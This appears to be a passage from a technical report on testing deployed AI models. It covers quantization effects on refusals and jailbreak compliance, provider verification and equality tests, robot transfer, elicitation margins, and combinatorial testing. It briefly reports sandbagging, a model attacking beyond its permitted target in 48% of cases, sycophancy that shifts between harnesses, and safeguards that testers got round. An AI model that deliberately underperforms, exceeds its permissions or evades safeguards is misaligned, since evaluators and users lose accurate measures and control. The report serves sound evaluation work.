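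Kaya first measured how much the results change when they should stay the same. An 8-bit copy is almost as accurate as the original, but only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word. A grading model's verdict changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies did not change detectably in any of the three models.

The effect of 4-bit compression varied by model. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in that test, but after compression it complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a refusal), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

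Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would cause these shifts by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern. Individual shuffled versions shifted by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in one file, and another 4-bit file of the same model may behave differently. Using human labels, Kaya estimated the Qwen shift at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

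A compressed model can still write well but refuse far fewer requests, so the usual shortcut of checking only its quality can miss a loss of safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 pairings of a model with a number format, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality score held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B in a 4-bit format called GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

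Both studies found little effect from Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format. It shifted neither of the two models in which Kaya had found an effect, and the largest change in refusals Kadadekar recorded with it was 2.7 points. But results for Llama 3.2 3B in other 4-bit formats conflict. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused 20.9 points less often, whereas Kaya's standard copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The studies also used different prompts and conversion software, so the format may not fully explain the difference. Measurements inside the models did not help either researcher predict which copies would change.

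### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI recalls that users of K2 Thinking kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many cases came from wrong decoding settings, so Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 in its own service's thinking mode. It then found wide gaps between its service and other providers running the same weights, and worried that users could not tell a weak model from a badly installed one.

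Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the original version of the tool, sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the replies with those of the official service. One score asks if the provider calls a tool on the same requests. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the provider does, and FN the number on which only the official service does. Then

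precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The repaired vLLM deployment called a tool on 1,325 requests, and the official service did so on 1,274. The published precision of 81.96% implies that both called a tool on 1,086 of the same requests. Recall was therefore 1,086/1,274, or 85.24%, and F1 was 83.57%.

The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. For vLLM it was 1,007 of 1,325 calls, or 76%. Many of the invalid calls named tools that appeared in the conversation history but were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a filter that lets the model generate only the names of available tools.

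Moonshot published these results, among others, from tests on 15 November 2025:

| Model and provider | Requests with a tool call | F1 against official service | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, official service | 1,274 | | 100% |
| K2 0905, Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |
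| K2 Thinking, official service | 1,958 | | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |

Nebius and Chutes had opposite faults, which the F1 scores don't show. The totals imply that Nebius called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where the official service did. Chutes called one on nearly all of the 1,958 requests where the official service did, but also on about 1,745 others. Unwanted calls are the more worrying fault for an agent that can issue refunds.

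Even when Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, F1 averaged only 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, so the company set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. That variation will hide slight changes in a provider's behaviour. Neither score measures whether a call is right. A refund to the wrong card passes both if the official service also called a tool and the card number is in the correct format.

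The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released alongside Kimi K2.6, has six parts:

- a preliminary check that the provider enforces the required settings
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a harder set of image questions, which exposes faults in image processing
- mathematics problems with very long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from compression
- the tool-call test
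- a full coding task for agents, which Moonshot has not released

The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. All six parts check that the model works properly and none measures refusals, so a compressed copy that had lost much of its tendency to refuse could pass them all.

### Testing two endpoints for equality

An integrator may have no help from the developer and no way to inspect the provider's machines. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the text of the replies. The integrator picks a set of prompts, collects several replies to each from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider's endpoint (the address to which customers send requests), and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

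The test here measures the similarity between two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It adds the average similarity between pairs of trusted replies to the average between pairs of endpoint replies, then subtracts twice the average between a trusted reply and an endpoint reply. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the distributions of trusted and endpoint replies are equal.

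For example, suppose a prompt has two possible one-letter answers, A and B, and the trusted model gives A 90% of the time while the endpoint gives A 60% of the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two endpoint replies with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one reply from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

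Chance alone usually makes the measured discrepancy differ from zero. The tester therefore shuffles the replies between the two collections many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the original, the tester flags the endpoint.

With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked copies, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much worse at telling the 16-bit format FP16 from full precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One endpoint's output differed from that of Meta's published weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results are more than two years old and are weak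 evidence about the same companies' services today.

More recent methods try to identify models from less text or from other evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers, and *AgentProv* compares choices of tool, which its designers consider less sensitive to a provider's added prompt. All these methods establish a model's identity, which is only part of what an integrator wants to know. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing such a test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

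An equality test can also raise a false alarm, because with enough replies it will detect any difference in distribution, including one with no effect on safety. In Kaya's experiments, the wording of the 8-bit copies' replies changed considerably while the refusal rate stayed steady. The opposite also occurred. With only half of the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text, but its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower.

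### When the model gets a new body

A chat model's only hardware is the server, but a robot foundation model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, also depends on the robot's body. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gap" for the distance between what robots can share, such as a trained model, and the actions that a particular robot can carry out.

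They sort the remaining work on a new robot into four kinds. Engineers may have to connect the model's plans to the robot's skills. Engineers also have to match the model's output to the robot's controller, since the same command can produce a different speed or distance on another arm. They have to get contact and force right, because a hand with a different number of fingers touches a cup in different places. They also have to make the robot stop safely and recover when something goes wrong.

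Three of the researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by where the main work remained after transfer, and none ended up under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this as a sign of neglect and say the problem is not solved. The sorting was a matter of judgement, and all three agreed on the kind of remaining work for only ten groups. Most of their disagreements were about the boundary between controllers and contact. Their survey also covers efforts to pool data from many robots, which may narrow the gap. For now, a success rate from one robot does not even show how often people had to intervene to obtain it.

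*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested a pick-and-place task in simulation, in two stages. The first ran 20,000 trials, half on a Franka Panda arm and half on a UR5e, spread evenly over factors such as the object's weight and friction. The second ran 10,000 more Franka trials under conditions where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%, to map the border between success and failure. The extra trials only slightly improved a statistical model's ability to predict failures, from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

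These trials used a scripted controller, a conventional program that calculates the arm's movements. Its success rate was 74.3% on the UR5e, 61.6% on the longer UR10e and 9.6% on the shorter UR3e, which had to work at the limit of its reach. The rate on the Franka was 33.3%, but that arm also had a different gripper and faced more varied conditions, so the arm was not the only difference.

Kim then trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model further on tasks from a standard benchmark, LIBERO. The resulting model succeeded in 97.65% of trials in that benchmark's simulator, MuJoCo. The same weights failed in all 68 of ROBOGATE's scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim, missing the object every time. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68, so the tasks were possible.

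The cause is less clear than Kim suggests. According to one passage of the paper, the surroundings, camera and starting conditions were the same in both simulators, but another passage lists different objects, tables and camera placements. The scripted controller's success does not rule out a fault in the connection, because the controller calculates its movements and does not need the camera images that GR00T relies on. Six other entries, including the untrained version of GR00T, also scored zero, even in the easiest scenes. Either a large difference between the simulators or one wrong setting in the software that linked all the entries to Isaac Sim would explain those scores.

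Either way, an integrator would find that the checkpoint did not work in the new configuration. By the rule of three, failing all 68 scenarios puts its success rate there below about 4.4%. It had no collisions, however, while another model, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenarios.

### What a short conformance test can catch

A conformance test is a fixed set of trials that a new deployment must pass. Contracts sometimes require one. A few dozen trials are enough to catch a robot checkpoint that cannot pick anything up. A few hundred or a few thousand requests will catch a missing template marker, a different model served under the same name, or a provider that calls tools twice as often as it should.

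Moderate shifts in refusals are also within reach, if the test includes harmful requests and sends each one to both the original and the new deployment. If the verdict changes on a share *c* of *n* prompts, in both directions about equally, the 95% margin of error on the shift is roughly

2√(*c*/*n*)

If verdicts change on 10% of 400 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 10-point shift in Llama-3.2-3B. Reducing the margin to one point takes 4,000 prompts, the same number Moonshot uses to test tool calls.

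A test of that size can easily miss rare failures. If a new server introduces a fault that sends one refund in 10,000 to the wrong card, 4,000 refund requests have a 33% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰). The same limit applies to a robot that drops one load in 10,000 or rarely needs to recover from a bad grip. A system can also pass every scenario on a short list and still fail often elsewhere. The scripted controller that succeeded in all 68 of Kim's scenarios on the Franka arm failed in two thirds of the 10,000 conditions in the wider sample.

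A passing result may also not hold later. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) includes the time of measurement in its definition of a hosted model, because providers change their software and settings. Batch sizes change by the hour, so a test on a quiet night may run different arithmetic from one on a busy afternoon. Moonshot has published half of its tool-call requests, so a provider could tune its service to them. The retailer would do better to keep some test requests private and repeat them at irregular times.

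## Whether a test of the strongest setup can stand for the rest

Retesting every new combination of model, prompt, tools and harness is expensive, so for some dangers the developer can instead build the most powerful configuration it can and test that for the dangerous ability. If a model cannot break into a company's network with expert prompts, hacking tools and a large computing budget, it presumably cannot do so as a shoe shop's support agent.

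### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

- The tester's configuration brings out at least as much of the model's ability as any integrator's configuration will.
- The harm requires a certain level of ability.
- In the tester's configuration, the model falls short of that level.

Let *A(c)* be the model's ability in configuration *c*, *s* the tester's configuration, and *h* the minimum ability needed to do the harm. If *A(c)* ≤ *A(s)* for every *c*, and *A(s)* < *h*, then *A(c)* < *h* for every *c*. This argument is valid, so disagreement is about the two premises. If they hold, one test covers all 390,625 of the retailer's configurations and any that nobody has thought of yet.

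Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, which here means making *A(s)* as high as possible. Testers write better prompts, add tools, allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks. Because a refusal can look like an inability, they may also use a "helpful-only" version with few or no trained refusals. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to deal with, and the low score is weak evidence of the model's limits.

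The premise that the harm requires ability is plausible for an attack on a power grid. It is also true of a refund to the wrong card, but it doesn't help there, because any model that can operate the refund tool has enough ability to misuse it.

### What the EU Code requires and what developers report

Developers can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the context in which they expect customers to use it, for example by testing with equivalent harnesses and tools.

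The expected context includes integrations that the developer has planned or considered. It also includes those the developer knows are already used with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use. For example, a developer that knows shops have connected its last model to refund tools should test the new model with such tools. But this duty doesn't cover harnesses that the developer has never heard of or that don't exist yet. Measure 4.1 of the Code partly addresses this gap by requiring a safety margin for under-elicitation and for gains in ability after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

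Outsiders often cannot tell how well developers meet this standard, because they need a description of a tester's configuration to judge whether it was the strongest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several elicitation methods, including tools, harnesses and repeated attempts, although OpenAI did not specify which tests used some of them. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the comparison lists elicitation as "Not Mentioned". Those companies may have done work they did not publish, and some of the models came out before the Code.

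Reports that do describe elicitation may cover only a little of what an attacker could try. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list five ways to strengthen a hacking agent:

- more attempts at each task
- more steps in each attempt
- prompts that the model revises after a failure
- further training on the model's own successes
- a workflow that the model redesigns for itself

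According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only the extra attempts. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, Wei and colleagues raised an open-weight model's score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its baseline, without using a stronger model or outside knowledge.

An attacker may succeed at a task the model failed in every test trial simply by making more attempts. By the rule of three, a model that fails 100 independent trials may still succeed 3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Wei and colleagues point out that the number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. An attacker can retry endlessly on a file copied to a private computer, but a login page may lock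 the account after a few failures.

### Scores that rose in another harness

Researchers have repeatedly raised a model's score after its first test without changing its weights. CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, describes how the benchmark's maintainers had reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in their own harness. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini had shown them that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors then raised the score to 95%.

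However, Claude Code was not the strongest harness for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the maintainers' harness and almost ten points lower in Claude Code. A tester therefore has to try several harnesses with each new model and keep the best result.

Small settings can matter as much as a new harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, later found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra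 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features.

The ARC Prize results also show that a higher setting does not always improve performance. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% with low effort, and 62.7% with maximum effort.

The token budget is another part of the configuration that can hide a model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the test suite takes 12 hours.

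Larger token budgets help much less on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual. Average scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose usual budget is already large.

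A specialised harness does not always help either. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those two products with the simpler harnesses that the evaluation organisation METR uses in its own tests. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of resamplings of the data, about what chance would give. Yet the same model gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench. The CORE-Bench maintainers' harness may have been unusually poor for Opus 4.5, or performance on METR's tasks may depend less on the harness.

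Testers also can't count on better models to reduce the differences between setups. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses, 28 points, on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. One harness also had different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

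Future models may widen the gap between the strongest setup tested today and the strongest one available later. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one model wrote a harness meant to improve another model's score on a hidden benchmark. If this works well, a model released this year could run next year in a harness written by a model that does not exist yet.

### How large a margin these gains imply

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of a set of harmful tasks. To allow for a later gain of *g* percentage points, the developer should accept a test score no higher than (50 − *g*)%.

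| Observed difference | Gain in points | Highest acceptable test score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, new harness | 36.0 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, two settings | 25.0 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's features | 37.2 | 12.8% |
| Opus 4.7 on GAIA, best against worst harness | 28.0 | 22.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, larger budget | 11.9 | 38.1% |

These cases suggest a margin of 25 to 40 points when the tester has used a generic harness or a small budget. The typical gain is probably smaller, because people are more likely to publish a surprising gain than a failure to find one. But none of the tests involved a harmful ability, and future gains could be larger than any found so far.

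For time horizons, a ratio is a more natural margin than a number of points. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets one danger threshold at hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. AISI's larger budget multiplied the horizon by seven, so a developer who tests only with the small budget would need a result below 8/7 hours, or about 69 minutes, to allow for the same gain. A model with a two-hour horizon on the small budget would reach 14 hours with that gain, which is over the threshold. METR's threshold requires success only half the time, so it is easier to reach than AISI's 80% standard. AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that pace a sevenfold gain equals about 13 months of progress.

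A developer can justify a smaller margin by showing that more effort no longer raises the score. If *y(B)* is the score in percent at budget *B*, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the remaining growth as

*g* = (*y(B)* − *y(B/2)*) / log₁₀ 2

By one definition, growth is weak if the score rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in token budget. A model that scores 40% with five million tokens and 43% with ten million is still gaining about ten points per tenfold increase, so 43% is only a lower bound on what it can score. A model that has stopped gaining from more tokens can still gain from other changes to the setup. On HealthBench, a medical test, all six models stopped improving within the usual token budget, but letting them submit several answers and counting the best raised performance by 14.2 points.

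### Why the argument fails for tendencies

An ability is something a model can do in favourable conditions. A tendency is how often it does something, such as flattering a customer or exceeding its permissions, when it has the chance. The EU Code lists these separately, as capabilities and propensities. Developers who set risk tiers under the Code must define the tiers by capabilities and may also include propensities.

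A strong configuration usually offers everything a weaker one does, and a capable model can ignore the tools it doesn't need, so there is reason to expect *A(c)* ≤ *A(s)*. This reasoning doesn't apply to failure rates, because a better prompt or a longer memory can make a given failure more or less frequent.

Suppose the retailer tries a weaker harness that deletes old messages. Without a record of an earlier refund, the agent may pay the customer twice. A stronger harness that keeps the full history would prevent this, but it might also show the agent the customer's other orders, which it could then refund without permission. Because each harness is riskier for a different failure, the retailer has no single worst case to test.

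METR's comparison gives a small example of a model's habits changing between harnesses while its ability stays the same. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in both harnesses, but in several Claude Code runs it used up most of a limited supply of queries with an automatic script that failed to print the answers. This is an impression from reading transcripts, and there is no count for the other harness. Gringras gives stronger evidence, finding that map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so.

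Tendencies can also improve as models become more capable. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks anything beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The announcement also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For many cyber-attacks, developers can therefore no longer argue that the best models lack the ability, and have to rely on tendencies and safeguards instead.

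### What an adversarial search would have to show

Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that testers who don't know the worst configuration in advance can search for it. People or programs vary the prompt, tools and surroundings, keep the variants that fail most often, and vary those again. If a long and skilful search finds no configuration with a high failure rate, ordinary integrators are unlikely to build one.

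Searches of this kind usually find failures. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. For some types of malicious request, getting round the safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort for one of two models released six months apart as for the other. Measuring that effort is useful against attackers with limited time, but less useful against accidents, because an integrator can arrive at a bad configuration without any effort.

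To support a claim about accidents, the search would have to include ordinary variations, such as dropped messages and badly worded tool descriptions, as well as malicious prompts. By the rule of three, it would also need about 300 trials of each variation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The search also needs earlier results to indicate where to look next. If failures become more frequent as configurations get closer to the worst one, each round can improve on the last. But if only one exact combination fails and similar ones show no problems, a guided search does no better than chance. Testing 10,000 of the retailer's 390,625 configurations would then have a 2.6% chance of including the failing combination.

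Testers can check a search by asking colleagues to plant faulty configurations for it to find. If it finds all 30 independent faults, the rule of three puts its miss rate for faults of that kind below about 10%. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so a separate team should repeat the search with a different method. If that team finds a much higher failure rate, the original search did not come close to the worst case.

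## Combinatorial testing and the interactions it covers

Combinatorial testing uses a set of tests in which every small combination of values appears at least once, so if a failure needs only a few values to coincide, at least one test will include them. Unlike a guided search, it can find such a failure even when similar configurations show no sign of it.

The interaction strength of a failure, *t*, is the number of factors that must take particular values for the failure to occur. NASA (2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, so its strength is two. A covering array of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* factors appears at least once.

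### Five tests for four switches

Suppose the shoe retailer's agent has four features that can be on (1) or off (0), which makes 16 possible configurations. The retailer tests five of them:

| Test | Approval rule | Message filter | Refund tool | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | off | off | off | off |
| 0111 | off | on | on | on |
| 1011 | on | off | on | on |
| 1101 | on | on | off | on |
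| 1110 | on | on | on | off |

These tests cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of features. For any two features, test 0000 has both off. Each of the other four tests has exactly one feature off, so one test has only the first of the pair off, another has only the second off, and the remaining two have both on. The retailer would therefore catch a fault that appears whenever the refund tool and the browser are both on.

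Suppose the agent pays a fraudster whenever the refund tool is on and both safeguards are off. This failure has strength three, since it occurs only when the first three columns are 0, 0 and 1. Two of the 16 configurations, 0010 and 0011, meet that condition. The retailer has tested neither, because all three of its tests with the refund tool on also have at least one safeguard on. Covering every triple takes eight tests, such as the eight configurations with an even number of features on, which include 0011.

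### How arrays grow

Covering pairs is cheap because each test contains many of them. A test of four factors contains six pairs, and a test of the retailer's full list of eight factors contains 28. For two-valued factors, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact minimum. With *N* tests, a tester can cover every pair for up to

C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

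factors, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is *N*/2 rounded up. Five tests are enough for four factors, six for ten factors and ten for 126 factors, even though 126 switches have about 8.5 × 10³⁷ settings.

Arrays grow much faster with the number of values and the strength. If each factor has *v* values, any *t* factors have *vᵗ* combinations, and one test can contain only one of them, so the array needs at least *vᵗ* tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that a real array may be two to three times that size. For 20 factors with ten values each, that means about 20,000 tests to cover all 48,450,000 four-way combinations. The retailer has eight factors with five values each:

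| Strength | Combinations to cover | Minimum tests | Three times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 125 | 375 |
| 4 | 43,750 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 5 | 175,000 | 3,125 | 9,375 |
| 6 | 437,500 | 15,625 | 46,875 |

Even at strength four, the retailer would test less than 0.5% of its 390,625 configurations.

### How a generator builds an array

Finding the smallest array is usually too slow, so most generators build a reasonably small one by a greedy method, which makes the best immediate choice at each step. One such method, IPOG, adds one factor at a time. To cover every pair of settings across the retailer's four switches, it starts with all the settings of the first two: 00, 01, 10 and 11. It then adds to each row whichever value of the third switch covers more new pairs, which gives 000, 011, 101 and 110.

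Extending the rows again gives 0000, 0111, 1011 and 1100. The third and fourth switches are still never tested together as 01 or 10. No single test can contain both pairs, so IPOG adds two tests and finishes with six, one more than necessary. The extra test results from the greedy choice in the last row, where IPOG chose 0 because it covers two new pairs and 1 covers only one. Ending that row with 1 instead, to give 1101, would have left three missing pairs, but a single test, 1110, covers all three, for a total of five.

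Some combinations are impossible, such as a refund approval rule in an agent that can't issue refunds. Deleting the tests that contain them can leave other pairs untested, because those pairs may appear in no other test. The generator has to fit those pairs into valid tests instead. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four factors with three, three, two and two values make 36 setups. One forbidden combination rules out two of them, and nine tests cover every pair in the remaining 34.

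Forbidden pairs can also imply others. If approval rules require a refund tool and the refund tool requires order records, then approval rules without order records are impossible, even if nobody listed that pair. Serra and colleagues point out that once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard even for two-valued factors, so no known method is fast on every large case. The retailer should forbid only what its software makes impossible. If company policy bans a combination but the software allows it, someone may still set it up by accident, and an array that excludes the combination will not test it.

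### Measuring the tests a team already has

A team with thousands of existing tests can calculate which combinations those tests contain without running them. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define two measures in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*. Simple *t*-way coverage is the share of groups of *t* factors for which every combination of values appears in the tests. Total *t*-way coverage is the share of value combinations, across all groups, that appear. The retailer's five tests score 100% on both measures for pairs. For triples, the tests contain five of the eight combinations in each of the four groups, so total coverage is 20/32, or 62.5%, and simple coverage is zero.

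The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first used such measures on 7,489 tests of spacecraft software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei) describes a system with 82 variables: 75 with two values, two with four, two with six and three with only one. Engineers had written the tests to check normal operation, faults and performance, not to cover combinations. The tests contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98%. That is good coverage for tests with another purpose, but a covering array could have closed the remaining gaps with few tests. Because two of the variables have six values each, it would need at least 36 tests, but probably not many more.

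The same calculation works on a list of configurations already in use. Simos and colleagues applied it to lists of cipher suites, the sets of algorithms that secure web connections. A European list of 24 suites contained 86% of the possible pairs of components, while a much longer international list contained 45% because it included many more components. A model developer could apply it to its customers' configurations to find, for example, harnesses and tool sets that have never run together.

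Coverage is worth measuring only if test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults, and in ordinary software they seem to. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets on open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

### How many factors real failures needed

The case for stopping at a low strength comes from records of past failures. Kuhn and colleagues collected results from several kinds of software in their 2004 paper:

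| Software | Faults or failures that pairs would catch | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 recalls) | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | over 70% | 6 |
| Deep Space 1 software, planning faults | over 80% | not studied |
| Deep Space 1 software, engine and interface faults | about half | not studied |
| One screen of an administrative database (two faults) | both | 2 or fewer |

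Researchers added 329 error reports from a scientific data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to their study of software failures. In the systems for which they had full data, no failure took a combination of more than six factors to trigger. Testing pairs of factors missed about half of the faults in two parts of the Deep Space 1 software, an expert system (an older kind of AI) that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help.

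Later records fit the same pattern. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, listed six studies, including one of network security software, in which the maximum number of factors involved in a failure ranged from four to six. Kuhn called the data "certainly not conclusive", and in one study researchers had planted the faults. Kuhn's later summary, *Our Research Program*, reports a maximum of six factors across thousands of failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule and, with the qualification "within reason!", describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive".

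The structure of ordinary programs helps explain the rule. In the altitude example, the program first checks whether the altitude adjustment is zero and then, inside that branch, whether the flow is below 2.2. The faulty line runs only when both conditions hold. A failure of strength eight would usually need a faulty line inside eight nested checks, and few programs nest that deeply.

Simple failures are also overrepresented in the records, which contain only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that needs eight values to coincide is rare in use and hard to diagnose. In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough detail to count the factors. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events, as when a series of events deadlocked the Mars Pathfinder's software. Order matters in an AI agent too, because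 each tool call changes the model's next input.

### From a clean array to a safety claim

Suppose that the retailer runs an array of strength four and sees no failure. It could conclude that none of its 390,625 configurations fails if five assumptions hold:

- The list of factors is complete.
- The chosen values stand for all the others.
- No failure needs more than four factors.
- A test that contains a dangerous combination fails when it runs.
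- The oracle notices the failure.

Combinatorial testing assumes that testers have listed every factor that matters, which is hard because nobody lists a factor they haven't thought of. One cause of vLLM's trouble with Kimi K2 was how the server handled empty messages, which few integrators would have listed. If every test uses the same value of an unlisted factor, and only another value causes the failure, all the tests pass and the measured coverage is still 100%.

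To meet the second assumption, testers usually sort values into classes and test one from each. This works for a number such as a refund limit, since the same code probably handles $60 and $70, but it works badly for a system prompt, since five drafts cannot represent everything an integrator might write. Even "reduced precision" may not be a single class. Kaya's experiments with rounding errors suggest that two 4-bit versions of the same model can refuse at different rates.

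### An experiment with all 400 combinations

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested a space small enough to cover completely, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged each photograph in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, all at four levels. This made 20 damaged versions of each photograph and 20 of each question, which combine into 400 pairs. Including the undamaged originals and the pairs in which only the photograph or only the question was damaged, the models gave 2,646,000 answers.

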